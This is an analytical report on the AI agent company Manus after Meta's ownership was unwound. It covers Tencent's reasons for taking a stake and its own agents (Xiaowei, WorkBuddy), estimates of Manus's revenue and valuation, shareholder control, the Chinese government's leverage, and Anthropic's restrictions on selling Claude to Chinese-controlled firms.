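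Meta launched its own personal agent, Muse, in August, the month Manus announced its departure. By late October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Given the timing, Muse may contain some of what Meta learned from Manus, but the article does not make that connection, and no public evidence shows how much Manus's engineers influenced the work while they were at Meta, if at all. Meta also had its own reasons and resources for building an agent. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said on the April call that the company had been working towards personal agents since the previous year, and that its new Muse models now allowed it to build products it had previously prototyped on older or outside models.

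## Why did Tencent want a stake in Manus?

Tencent does not appear to have explained publicly why it wanted a larger stake in Manus. In July, the Financial Times's sources said Tencent expected the investment to complement its plans for AI agents, according to 凤凰网科技. A Bloomberg report in The Star described the deal as a chance for Tencent to gain access to agent technology as it tried to catch up in AI. Both explanations are plausible, because Tencent was building an agent into WeChat at the time. But it also had its own agents that did much the same work as Manus, and there is no public evidence that it has used Manus's technology.

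### Tencent's position in AI

In mid-2026 Tencent owned WeChat, China's most important app, but was far behind in chatbots. WeChat had more than 1.4 billion monthly users, including those of its Chinese version, Weixin. Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, had about 50 million monthly users in June, while Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 382 million. CNA's *Tencent built an empire on WeChat and gaming* (2026) takes the chatbot figures from the analytics firm QuestMobile.

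People in China use WeChat to send messages, shop, pay bills and deal with the government. If they began asking another company's AI agent to do these things, it could take over part of WeChat's role, so Tencent had more at stake than Yuanbao's ranking. Even so, it moved more slowly than ByteDance and Alibaba. Rui Ma, founder of the analysis platform Tech Buzz China, told CNA that mistakes in new features could have serious consequences because people rely so heavily on Tencent's services in their private and working lives.

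Tencent was also behind domestic rivals in AI models, according to FT中文网's *Tencent moves closer to launching AI agent for China’s most-used app*, published in June. It had recently overhauled the team that trains its Hunyuan (Hy) models, and in February it rebuilt the training system. The first result, a preview of Hunyuan 3, came out in April. Tencent had kept the model small to test the new system before training a larger one.

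Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 13 May that "agent AI represents a breakthrough use case" after chatbots and that agents were more valuable for getting work done, according to AllMind AI's transcript of Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He also argued that AI companies shouldn't pursue users the way internet companies had. An extra user costs an internet service very little, but an AI service has to pay for computing every time someone uses it, so it needs to find tasks that people value enough to pay for.

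The Financial Times quoted Lau's comment about agents in its July article on the Manus talks. The comment is good evidence that Tencent cared about agents, but weaker evidence of its interest in Manus, which Lau did not mention on the call. Meta still owned Manus then, and the plan for earlier investors to buy it back was not yet public.

### The agent inside WeChat

WeChat contains roughly 4 million mini programs, small apps that people can open without installing them, for example to buy coffee or book a tennis court. Lau had told investors in November 2025 that WeChat would ideally have its own agent eventually. According to Longport, a stock-trading platform that published part of the call, he argued that WeChat could learn what users wanted and carry it out because it combined conversations, content, mini programs and payments.

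In May he added that agents would be able to use the code of mini programs as "skills", ready-made abilities an agent can call on for a task. He gave no date, saying that Tencent still had to work out how to present this to users and how to involve the programs' owners.

Tencent began testing the agent, Xiaowei, in June. Testers open it through an icon that looks like two small eyes at the top left of WeChat's main screen, according to Leikeji's *WeChat's AI assistant Xiao Wei debuts*. In Tencent's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Lau said that Xiaowei could help people find products and place orders through mini programs. It runs on WeLM, a model that Tencent built for WeChat to protect privacy and keep costs low. The prototype could technically handle more complex tasks by itself, but Tencent made users confirm several steps for safety.

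Manus's experience might help Xiaowei handle a request such as booking a tennis court for Thursday evening and inviting a friend. The agent has to find mini programs that offer courts, compare times and prices, and choose one. If the court is gone by the time it tries to book, it has to notice and look for another. Then it has to get the user's approval, pay, and send the friend the right details. An early mistake, such as reading the wrong date, could lead it to pay for a court nobody can use.

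A harness is the software that carries out a model's chosen actions and handles errors. Manus is largely a harness, and by mid-2026 its team had spent more than a year improving it for real customers. Tencent needed the same kind of expertise. Lau said in August that the company was upgrading Xiaowei's harness to support many more users.

Manus also had experience in reducing computing costs, which generally rise with the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. According to its developers, some configurations of Manus 2.0, released in September, used 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous version and finished tasks 28.2% faster. These figures appear in *Manus выходит на рынок смартфонов. Первым станет Oppo Find X10* (2026), a Russian report on a later partnership. Similar savings would be valuable in an assistant meant for more than a billion people.

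But Tencent could not simply have put Manus into WeChat. Its engineers had designed Manus to run long tasks on a virtual machine, using powerful models such as Claude. Xiaowei uses a smaller model and works mainly with mini programs, whose owners can adapt them for agents. Tencent would probably have gained more from the Manus engineers' knowledge of planning, memory and error recovery than from their existing code.

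Lau's later comments also suggest that cost limited Xiaowei more than a lack of expertise did. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's November earnings call, quotes him as saying that Xiaowei was deliberately less powerful than Muse, Meta's personal agent. Tencent wanted to give all of WeChat's users an adequate assistant first and improve it as computing became cheaper. Lau expected it to match Muse within a year to 18 months. At the time of the call, Xiaowei had 30 million daily users, about 2% of WeChat's monthly users.

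### Tencent's ties with Xiao Hong

Xiao built products for WeChat long before he built an agent. His first company, Nightingale Technology in Wuhan, made Yiban, a tool for managing the WeChat accounts that businesses and publishers use to reach their followers, according to 智东西's *135亿！Manus收购案重大转机，传腾讯出手* (2026). 凤凰网科技 describes his venture before Manus as a platform for managing customer relationships through WeChat. His early business therefore depended on Tencent's app, and he had a good idea of what companies wanted to do with it.

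Tencent first invested in Butterfly Effect in December 2024, about three months before Manus launched. It joined HSG and ZhenFund in a funding round that valued the company at $85 million, including the new money. It invested again in the April 2025 round led by Benchmark, according to company records that 林 cites. Tencent had therefore backed Xiao's team before Meta agreed to pay billions for Manus.

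The relationship apparently continued while Meta owned Manus. The Financial Times's sources said Tencent had opened the unreleased WeChat agent to a small group of experts for feedback, and that Xiao, the head of Manus, was among the first outsiders to try it. FT中文网's June report said tests with outside users had not begun, so Xiao probably took part between then and 10 July, when the Financial Times reported his involvement. The buyback was not finished at that point, so Meta still formally owned Manus.

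The invitation suggests that Tencent valued Xiao's opinion of agents, and shows that it could get his advice without first becoming Manus's largest outside shareholder. A larger stake would have given Xiao and his team more reason to keep helping, but the sources did not say that Tencent asked for this help as part of the deal.

### Tencent's other AI investments

Bloomberg reported in July that, besides Manus, Tencent was backing the Chinese AI startups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Unlike Manus, both companies train models, so the investments gave Tencent an interest in two parts of the industry when it was unclear which would make the most money.

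These investments can make strategic sense even if Tencent gets no special access to the technology. Tencent already runs DeepSeek's models alongside its own Hunyuan models in WorkBuddy, its office agent. It doesn't need a stake for that, because DeepSeek publishes models that other companies can download and run. But if DeepSeek becomes more successful than Hunyuan, Tencent would benefit as a shareholder. A stake in Manus would offer similar protection if customers prefer Manus to Tencent's own agents.

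Tencent could also afford to invest without a detailed plan for using the technology. The whole of Manus cost about 13.5 billion yuan at the $2 billion valuation. Tencent's net profit in the first three months of 2026 was 58.1 billion yuan, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese tech giant Tencent sees Q1 profit jump after AI bets* (2026). Its investments in other companies, as listed by 卫夕指北 in November, came to about 900 billion yuan, and the price of Manus was 1.5% of that. Tencent's new AI products lost 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than the buyers paid for Manus.

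The size of Tencent's stake doesn't reliably show how interested it was in Manus's technology. Tencent became the largest outside shareholder by taking Benchmark's former stake. It may have done so partly because, as an existing investor with plenty of money, it was the obvious buyer. If Caiwen's source was right that regulators directed the change of ownership, Tencent may also have wanted to help Beijing settle the case, though there is no direct evidence of that.

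### Tencent's own agents and models

Tencent was already building products similar to Manus's, which is the main reason to doubt that it needed Manus's technology. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post in July 2025 that Chinese technology companies were moving into the gap Manus left when it moved to Singapore. Tencent's cloud business had just shown a dozen agents at a conference in Shanghai, including one that could plan and run a marketing campaign.

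WorkBuddy followed in March 2026. It can divide a complicated office task among several agents and choose models and skills for each part. In August, Lau described it in terms close to a description of Manus, as a flexible workspace with a harness underneath that would help people use many different models. WorkBuddy also had the advantage of working with WeChat and the other Tencent products that Chinese companies already used.

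WorkBuddy grew quickly. Around the end of October, Tencent said WorkBuddy had handled more than 9 billion task requests since launch and that half of China's 500 largest companies used it (Arab News, 2026). By November it had more than 10 million daily users (The Standard, *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*, 2026). Lau put its annualised revenue at more than $500 million.

That revenue figure needs some caution because Tencent calculated it from only seven days of sales. 卫夕指北 points out that those days fell around the release of a new Hunyuan model and the end of a free offer. The figure was also gross revenue, so it included money Tencent had to pass on to the developers of other models used in WorkBuddy.

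Most of WorkBuddy's growth came after the July talks, so it isn't evidence of how confident Tencent was when it agreed to buy. But in May, Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, already believed that WorkBuddy was the most widely used work agent in China. Tencent already had agents to sell, so at most it wanted to improve them or own part of a competitor that sold mainly abroad.

Manus trains no base model, so it could do even less for Tencent's models. Tencent closed some of the gap by itself, releasing a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the full version on 4 November. On 16 November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for overseas data centres to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. No agent company could solve this problem for Tencent. Lau said the rule would affect training and could delay the next Hunyuan model.

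The delay could make Manus's skills more useful, since a good harness can get better work out of an existing model. But buying a minority stake would not give Tencent the right to copy Manus's code or other technology. Tencent would normally need a licence or some other agreement with Manus, and the other shareholders could object if the terms favoured Tencent at Manus's expense.

Tencent's interest in agents probably made Manus more attractive, but the stake looks more like an affordable way to maintain ties with a good team than a purchase of technology Tencent lacked. The strategic explanation would be stronger if Tencent had negotiated access to Manus's code or engineers, but no reports of the deal mention such terms.

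### Has Tencent worked with Manus since the buyback?

By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have announced a joint product or a technology licence. They could have a private agreement, but their public plans give little sign of one. In prepared remarks on 12 August, the day after Manus announced that it was leaving Meta, Tencent's executives discussed WorkBuddy, Xiaowei and Hunyuan at length but did not mention Manus. In late October Tencent launched Buddy One, an office package that combines WorkBuddy with Tencent's document editor, video meetings and search, according to Exame's *Tencent lança Buddy One, aposta chinesa contra OpenAI e Anthropic em agentes* (2026).

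Manus has been preparing to return to China. On 28 September it announced that it was building a team to develop products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. It also said its cooperation with Chinese model developers and other partners was "progressing steadily", but did not name them. They could include Tencent or Alibaba, whose Qwen models Manus had adapted for its first agent.

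A Chinese version of Manus would give Tencent a more practical reason to work with the company. Claude is not officially available in China, so Manus would need another model there, as well as computing power and a way to reach customers. Tencent could offer its Hunyuan model, computing power from its cloud business and access to customers through WeChat. But Manus might then compete with WorkBuddy for customers, and Tencent would have to decide how much to help a company it only partly owned.

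Manus's clearest partnership since the buyback is with the phone maker Oppo. In October Oppo announced that it would build Manus into its AI system, starting with the Find X10 series, so that its phones could carry out tasks across apps and online services. An analyst had asked Lau in May whether phone makers' agents might threaten one inside WeChat, and Lau replied that such agents would need permission from the apps they used. Tencent's stake has evidently not stopped Manus from helping Oppo build such an agent, which could one day compete with Xiaowei.

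## Was $2 billion a low price for Manus?

The price was probably low, though by less than the company's growth suggests. Manus's annualised revenue was about $100 million when Meta bought it and reportedly $400 million to $500 million by June 2026, yet the earlier investors paid the same $2 billion to buy it back. About two months after the buyback, new investors put money in at a reported valuation of $4 billion. Part of that increase reflects risks that had faded by then.

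### The revenue figures

Manus first published its annualised revenue in August 2025, when a spokesperson said the company calculated it by multiplying the past 30 days' subscription revenue by 12, according to 聯合新聞網's *首度公布商業化進展 陸AI代理平台Manus收入運行率達27億引關注*. The result was $90 million for all of Butterfly Effect's products, most of it from Manus. Xiao, the chief executive, said the company did not count customers' annual payments as immediate revenue. Doing so would have produced a figure above $120 million, which he called incorrect.

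On 17 December 2025, Manus announced annualised recurring revenue of $100 million, or more than $125 million including usage-based and other income. At $2 billion, Meta paid about 20 times recurring revenue and 16 times total revenue. Meta reportedly paid more than $2 billion, which would make both multiples higher.

The June figures come from The Information's anonymous sources. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters story with the amount in Singapore dollars, gives The Information's figure as about $500 million. A Taiwanese summary, 鉅亨網's *買了又得賣？* (2026), gives $400 million to $500 million, reached "in recent weeks". Manus did not comment.

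The Chinese business outlet LatePost published different numbers in August. According to its article *Manus第二季，浪子回头* (2026), daily revenue rose from $300,000 to nearly $1.5 million in three months, and for a time exceeded DeepSeek's. Annualised, that is a rise from about $110 million to almost $550 million. But the same article puts Manus's annualised recurring revenue at more than $300 million. That figure may leave out usage-based sales, or daily revenue may have fallen from its peak.

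| Date | Annualised revenue | Source of the revenue figure | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $100 million (recurring) | Manus | $2 billion | 20 |
| December 2025 | $125 million (total) | Manus | $2 billion | 16 |
| June 2026 | $400–500 million | The Information's unnamed sources | $2 billion | 4–5 |
| August 2026 | More than $300 million (recurring) | LatePost | $2 billion | Less than 7 |

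None of these figures is audited, and the usual comparison of $100 million with $500 million may mix two measures. If the June figure covered all revenue, it should be compared with $125 million, which would mean sales grew three- to fourfold rather than four- to fivefold.

That growth is plausible. Manus said in December that it had been growing by more than 20% a month since October. At 20% a month, $125 million would become about $373 million in six months, so slightly faster growth would have been enough to reach $400 million by June.

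### Why the price did not rise with revenue

The owner of a company whose revenue had quadrupled would normally ask for more money and invite bids. Meta had little chance to do either, because regulators reportedly wanted a strict return to the situation before it bought Manus and kept new bidders out. A large profit for Meta would have been hard to reconcile with that aim, which would explain why the parties kept to a valuation the company had outgrown. This is an inference, because the authorities did not publish a required price.

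Other investors apparently thought $2 billion was cheap. LatePost reports that investment firms had avoided Manus during the investigation but began to see a chance to profit in June and July. One investor told the outlet they would be keen to take part if the buyers were short of money. Others prepared funds for the first round after Manus's return. Firms risk nothing by expressing interest in a deal that is closed to outsiders, but some of these may have been serious, and an open sale would probably have brought Meta a higher price.

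### Reasons to discount the growth

The Next Web points out that Manus's revenue climbed while it had access to Meta's traffic and advertising channels, which the buyback would take away. Manus's list of product announcements dates its connections to Instagram and Ads Manager to 18 March 2026. These would have made the agent more useful to advertisers on Meta's platforms.

It is hard to tell how much this helped. Manus was growing quickly before Meta bought it, and LatePost does not say when the three months in which daily revenue rose fivefold began. If it was January, the surge came while Meta was absorbing Manus, but if it was around the April order, much of the surge came while the two companies were separating, and Meta's channels probably mattered less.

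The cost of using other companies' models is a more lasting problem. In early 2025, Claude and other tools cost Manus an average of $2 a task, according to The Standard's *AI agent Manus seeks US500 valuation*. At that rate, a customer on the cheapest plan, which was $19 a month, became unprofitable on the tenth task of the month. That cost has probably changed a good deal since then.

Agents are expensive to run because the model rereads the record of the task before each new action. According to 嗅态 (2026), in *Manus的生存悖论*, the models take in about 100 times as much text as they produce. Manus can reduce the cost by arranging the record so that the model provider can reuse its earlier processing of the same text, which is called caching. But 嗅态 argues that Manus still pays the model provider, a future competitor, for every task it sells.

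A multiple of revenue is a poor guide to Manus's value because part of that revenue goes towards models and computing. The proportion is not public, but if it were 60%, annualised revenue of $500 million would leave $200 million for salaries, marketing and profit. The $2 billion price would be ten times that amount.

Manus has tried to bring the cost down. Cascade, the version of its harness released in September, cost 32% less to run than the previous system in one configuration the company tested, according to Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements. The next day Manus introduced Flex, which lets customers connect their own account with a model provider and pay the provider directly. Manus then avoids the cost of the model but loses the revenue from reselling it.

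Model developers also sell their own agents. Bloomberg's September story in The Business Times describes Anthropic's Claude and Moonshot's Kimi as increasingly able to handle general desktop tasks as well as Manus. Anthropic has an especially strong position because it can sell Claude directly to Manus's customers, while Manus has to buy access to Claude. In *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投*, 张 reports a view that such products leave less room for independent general-purpose agents, and that free open-source agents add to the pressure. Some early users also said they no longer felt the amazement they had when Manus first appeared.

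Manus's sales are the best argument against this pessimism. They multiplied while Claude, ChatGPT and other products were adding similar abilities, so many customers evidently still thought Manus was worth paying for. Manus can also choose among models, which gives it some bargaining power with suppliers. But as 嗅态 notes, its neutrality is valuable only while the leading models are fairly close in ability. If one became much better than the rest, Manus would have to buy access on the developer's terms or offer customers something worse.

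### The October funding round

On 8 October 2026, Butterfly Effect announced on WeChat that it had raised more than $500 million. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two investment firms active in China, as the lead investors. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part.

Manus did not disclose a valuation, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. The widely repeated figure of $4 billion comes from Bloomberg's September story, whose sources said the terms could still change. 张 gives $4 billion as the final valuation, but the only evidence for this is that Manus raised about as much as Bloomberg had said it would. That makes the figure likely but doesn't confirm it.

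钛媒体's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* describes the $4 billion as a post-money valuation, which includes the new investment. If the round raised exactly $500 million, the company was worth $3.5 billion beforehand, and the investors in the round together received 12.5% of it. Headlines about a doubled valuation therefore overstate the gain for existing shareholders, whose shares rose 75% in value, assuming all the money went into new shares.

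The October investors also paid a lower multiple of revenue than Meta had. They reportedly paid 8 to 10 times revenue, if sales had stayed at the June level of $400 million to $500 million. At Meta's multiple of 20, the company would have been worth $8 billion to $10 billion. But the October investors were buying minority stakes, while Meta had bought control of the company and its staff, for which buyers usually pay extra. Competition and model costs probably lowered the multiple too.

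Boyu and IDG had not taken part in the shareholders' buyback of Manus, so they had no earlier stake that a higher price would make look more valuable. The price they agreed to is therefore better evidence of Manus's worth than the $2 billion buyback price. It is still inexact, because startup investors often receive shares that entitle them to be repaid before other owners if the company sells for a low price, and they may accept a higher valuation in return. The terms of this round are not public.

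### Manus 2.0 and Cue

The new investors were backing a company that had just expanded its product range. Manus 2.0, released on 28 September, can start work when something happens in a connected service, such as an email arriving. It also has tools for making games and editing video, so a customer can change the music in a video without asking the agent to remake the whole video. In August, a person at Manus had told LatePost that version 2.0 was finished and would come out once the Meta deal was fully over.

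Cue, released the same day, is a separate app for personal tasks. Each agent in it has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. An agent can answer calls, make payments within a budget the user sets, and share work with other agents in a group chat. The app puts Manus in competition with its former owner, Meta, whose Muse agent does similar things.

嗅态 argues that Cue could give Manus an advantage that lasts even when it changes models. Over time, an agent would accumulate a user's messages, payments and completed tasks, which would make the user less likely to leave. But people would first have to trust an agent with their email and money. At launch Cue was free and required an invitation code, so it probably added very little to revenue before the October round.

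### Who gained, and what Meta gave up

The investors who took part in the buyback gained the most. In the summer they paid Meta $200 million for each 10% of Manus, a stake worth about $350 million by October at the reported valuation. For the whole company, the gain was about $1.5 billion, shared among the returning investors and, if Bloomberg is right that they joined the buyback, the founders.

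The buyers had taken risks to earn the $1.5 billion. When they agreed to pay $2 billion, Manus still had to separate from Meta, delete customers' data and show that it could keep its staff. Xiao and Ji reportedly could not leave China. By the end of September, Manus was operating independently, and the two men had appeared at its product launch in Singapore. Some of the $1.5 billion was a reward for taking on these problems, and some was probably a discount because Meta had to sell to a small group.

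For now, the gain is also only on paper. Manus will not start the process of listing its shares in Hong Kong until at least 2027, a source told Reuters, according to AsiaOne. Another sale to a large American company looks unlikely after the April order, so shareholders who want cash may have to wait or find a private buyer.

Meta gave up most of this increase, along with a product that was already earning money. At the time of the purchase, The Straits Times' *Meta to acquire Singapore-based AI start-up Manus* noted that subscriptions could bring Meta a quicker return on its AI spending. But even $500 million a year is about 0.2% of Meta's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so losing the team and the product probably mattered more than the lost revenue.

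Benchmark, which had stayed out of the buyback, missed the later increase as well.

### Revenue since the split

Manus does not appear to have published a revenue figure since it became independent. The most recent figures are LatePost's from 12 August, before the company deleted customers' data. In early December, Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reported that people familiar with Manus considered its operations stable, but gave no new sales figures.

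The gap matters because the August data deletion closed the accounts of Manus's newest customers in the affected regions, who had contributed to the growth between December and June. Some will have bought new plans, while others may have moved to a competitor. If the affected regions were large, annualised revenue could have been well below $500 million when the October investors paid, and they would have paid a higher multiple of it. At $300 million, for example, a $4 billion valuation would be about 13 times revenue.

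Manus has since tried to sell more to companies. On 13 October it introduced a team plan that starts at $20 a month per paid user, with more expensive options for large organisations. Business customers tend to stay longer than individuals once they have built their work around a product, although Claude and Tencent's WorkBuddy also compete for them.

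## What does Tencent own, and how independent is Manus?

Tencent owns the stakes that it and Benchmark held in Manus before the Meta deal, which makes it the largest outside shareholder. Neither company has published the percentage. A rough estimate is 15% to 20%, too little to control Manus by votes alone, and the three founders still run the company. Manus is much less independent of the Chinese government, which has already forced Meta to give it up. Manus's access to Claude may also depend on how Anthropic classifies the new owners.

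### How large is Tencent's stake?

The reports that Tencent took over Benchmark's stake come from anonymous sources, and none gives a figure. As of early December, Manus had not disclosed its new shareholding structure, according to World Journal's *拓中市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體*.

The best basis for an estimate is Benchmark's investment in spring 2025. Benchmark led a $75 million round at a post-money valuation of $500 million, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Just Bought Manus, an AI Startup Everyone Has Been Talking About*. The investors in that round therefore received a combined 15% of the company ($75 million ÷ $500 million). If Benchmark supplied all the money and still had 15% when Meta bought Manus, Tencent later paid Meta $300 million for that stake at the buyback valuation of $2 billion.

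This is in addition to Tencent's earlier holding, whose size is unknown. If Tencent put $5 million into the December 2024 round, which valued Butterfly Effect at $85 million, it would have owned 5.9%, and the spring 2025 round would have reduced that to 5%. With Benchmark's 15%, Tencent would have held 20% after the buyback.

The person close to Manus told Caixin that Benchmark had been the largest shareholder before the Meta deal, so Tencent must have held a smaller stake. If Benchmark held 15%, the two together held less than 30%.

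The October funding round then reduced the share of any existing owner who did not take part. At the reported valuation, the round's investors got about 12.5% of Manus, so an owner with 15% who did not invest would have ended up with 13.1% (15% × 87.5%).

| Assumptions | Tencent's stake after the buyback | Value at $2 billion | Stake after October if Tencent had not taken part |
|---|---|---|---|
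| Benchmark had 15%; Tencent's earlier holding left out | 15% | $300 million | 13.1% |
| Benchmark had 15%; Tencent had 5% | 20% | $400 million | 17.5% |
| Benchmark had 10%; Tencent had 5% | 15% | $300 million | 13.1% |
| Benchmark had 15%; Tencent had almost as much | Just under 30% | Just under $600 million | Just under 26.3% |

Tencent took part in October, but the amount it invested is not public. It would have needed to invest $75 million to keep a 15% stake at 15%. Tencent is probably still the largest outside shareholder, because even an investor that supplied the whole $500 million would own only 12.5%.

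These figures could change for several reasons. Benchmark probably did not supply all $75 million, since company records show Tencent invested in the same round. If Benchmark put in $50 million, it received 10%, as in the third row. Manus has never confirmed the $500 million valuation, and if that figure excluded the new money, $75 million would have bought 13%. Benchmark may also have acquired shares outside the round, and any shares issued to employees later in 2025 would have reduced existing shareholders' percentages. A different October valuation would change the last column.

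### Who makes the decisions?

The three founders still manage Manus, according to Lianhe Zaobao's report on the company's September notice. The notice does not make clear which of their decisions the shareholders can block.

Xiao gave a similar assurance when Meta bought the company, saying Manus would gain a stronger foundation "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made", according to The Independent's *Meta buys startup Manus in latest move to advance its artificial intelligence*. But he was to report directly to Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer, according to *Meta strikes a deal to acquire Manus*. Meta owned the whole company, so it could have replaced him. Tencent could not replace him on its own with a minority stake, unless a contract with the other shareholders gave it that right.

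Tencent's power to block decisions depends on where the parent company is incorporated. Company law usually requires a special resolution for the most important decisions, such as changing a company's internal rules. In the Cayman Islands, a special resolution normally needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block it alone. In Singapore it needs three-quarters, so just over a quarter is enough to block it. A Cayman company owned the Singapore business in 2025, but the accounts of the buyback do not identify the company whose shares Tencent bought. A stake of 15% or 20% would not let Tencent block a special resolution alone in either place, but a stake of almost 30% would in Singapore.

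In a startup, the shareholders' agreement often matters more than these thresholds. Venture investors commonly require the company to get their consent before it sells itself, borrows heavily or issues shares that rank ahead of theirs. Sometimes each large investor has this veto, and sometimes the investors decide by majority vote among themselves. With a majority vote, Tencent's share of the vote would be larger than its stake in the company, because founders' and employees' shares would not count.

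The agreement also usually sets out who can appoint directors. Benchmark had a director, Chetan Puttagunta, but buying Benchmark's old shares would not automatically have given Tencent that seat. There is no public report on whether Tencent has a director at Manus. If it does, there could be a conflict of interest, because Tencent sells a competing agent, WorkBuddy, and a director would normally see Manus's prices, product plans and sales. Companies sometimes handle such conflicts by asking the director to leave during the relevant discussions, or by giving the investor financial reports but no seat.

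Tencent doesn't always keep the votes that come with its shares. Soulgate, the company behind the Chinese social app Soul, reports in its draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing that a Tencent subsidiary holds 85.1 million shares and the founder's holding company holds 48.6 million. But under two agreements, from 2021 and 2025, the founder votes 36.5 million of Tencent's shares. At one vote a share, that gives the founder 85.1 million votes and Tencent 48.6 million.

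Manus could have an arrangement like Soulgate's, or Tencent could have negotiated stronger rights than an investor of its size usually gets. The Soulgate case shows only that Tencent is willing to hold the larger stake in a company with fewer of the votes. Tencent had more reason than usual to accept such terms at Manus, because the founders' cooperation was a large part of what it was paying for.

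Tencent may also have informal influence. It invested in Xiao's first company, Nightingale Technology, according to etnet's *Manus繼DS後竄紅，背後公司叫「蝴蝶效應」* (2025), so Xiao has dealt with it as a shareholder for years and may listen to it without any legal duty to do so. But the available evidence still favours the July description of Tencent as a minority investor in a company that its founders run.

### How much power does Beijing have over Manus?

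The Chinese government can influence Manus without owning shares. None of the investors Manus has named is a state fund, yet Beijing forced Meta to sell the whole company and reportedly decided who could buy it. Those limits also applied to Tencent.

Some of this power comes from the government's authority over people. In January, before the founders' travel limits became public, The Straits Times' *The identity politics of Chinese firms in Singapore* noted that Beijing could at least exert power over its own citizens, and that Xiao reportedly still had Chinese nationality. A Singapore lawyer quoted in the article thought Beijing might well be able to force the deal to be reversed. The lawyer compared Beijing's power to that of American sanctions, which affect any Singapore bank that uses the American banking system.

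Beijing has since eased its pressure on the founders. People who spoke to Lianhe Zaobao said that by 8 October Xiao and Ji no longer faced limits on leaving China, that Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore, and that Manus was keeping its overseas headquarters in Singapore. But the government could restrict the founders' travel again, and a larger team in China would give it more people to question or detain in a future dispute.

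Technology is another source of power. In January, Cui Fan, an economics professor who advises the commerce ministry, wrote that a key question was what technology Manus's Chinese entities had transferred abroad, and when and how, according to The Business Times' *Beijing looms large over Singapore-based Manus’ deal with Meta*.

This question could become harder for Manus now that it is hiring in Beijing. In 2025, the company could argue that its future work would happen in Singapore. If engineers in Beijing write part of the next product, sending that work to Singapore could count as a new technology export from China. Most software does not need an export licence, but Cui noted that China's restricted list includes a method of pushing personalised information to users based on data analysis. A personal agent that learns what its user wants might come close to that description.

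The new owners also give Beijing less reason to object to the company. A person close to the buyback told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese capital now dominates Manus's shareholding. Less than a year earlier, Meta had promised that no Chinese ownership would remain. Manus's largest investors have other businesses in China and would put those businesses at risk by resisting the government on Manus's behalf, though Chinese ownership does not make Manus a state company.

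### Will Manus become a Chinese company?

Manus has also reportedly considered moving its legal home back to China. Bloomberg's sources described the plan in May, in The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*. At the time, the founders hoped to buy out Meta with about $1 billion from outside investors. Under the plan, they would have set Manus up as a Chinese joint venture with those investors before listing its shares in Hong Kong.

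A joint venture here is a company incorporated in China with both Chinese and foreign owners. Bloomberg's sources said the arrangement would make Manus's structure more compliant while still letting it raise US dollars. Chinese startups have often raised dollars through a Cayman Islands holding company instead, but Beijing had begun to restrict Hong Kong listings by offshore companies with Chinese businesses.

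The idea outlasted the founders' original financing plan. In June, while the earlier investors were preparing their own buyback, The Information reported that Manus was still considering a joint venture incorporated in China, according to Reuters. In September, The Wall Street Journal's sources again mentioned a possible restructuring for a Hong Kong listing, according to Cadena 3's *Manus busca una valoración de $4 mil millones en nueva ronda*. No outlet has reported that Manus has carried out the plan, and the listing process will not begin before 2027.

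If Manus did become a joint venture, the Chinese government's legal position would be much simpler. In April its lawyers had to stretch the idea of an investment in China to cover the purchase of a Singapore company. The foreign investment rules would clearly cover a foreign takeover of a company incorporated in China. Chinese courts and regulators would also have direct authority over the parent company, not just over its staff and subsidiaries in China.

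The shareholders might still accept this because a listing would give them a way to sell. Beijing's approval would matter for a Hong Kong listing whatever the structure. A company incorporated in China must file its plans with the Chinese securities regulator before listing abroad or in Hong Kong.

A listing would also make it easier for outsiders to judge how independent Manus is, because Hong Kong prospectuses disclose large shareholders and any voting arrangements. Tencent's position at Manus is not public, but its position at Soulgate is because of these disclosure rules.

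### Could Manus lose access to American models?

Manus runs on other companies' models, so it depends on their willingness to sell to it. Anthropic already kept Claude out of China. In September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a ban on companies elsewhere whose ownership subjects them to control from China or other unsupported regions. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated.

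The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that Anthropic's rule still applies when a company buys Claude through a cloud provider, and names Tencent among the companies it could affect. But Tencent's stake alone would not put Manus over the 50% threshold, even at the top of the estimate.

The other shareholders make the calculation harder. HSG, ZhenFund and Boyu all invest mainly in China, but Chinese investment firms often hold shares through funds registered elsewhere, with money from investors in many countries. Their combined stake in Manus is unknown. The founders' shares would not count towards the 50% example in the 2025 rule, because the founders are people, not companies with headquarters in China. Anthropic could still decide that Manus was under Chinese control, because the rule is broader than that example.

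A new version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It covers organisations directly or indirectly under the predominant control of individuals or companies from unsupported regions, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). Because control by individuals counts, the founders also matter in deciding whether the policy applies. It covers the use of Claude's apps, the API developers use to build on its models, and sales through cloud platforms and authorised resellers.

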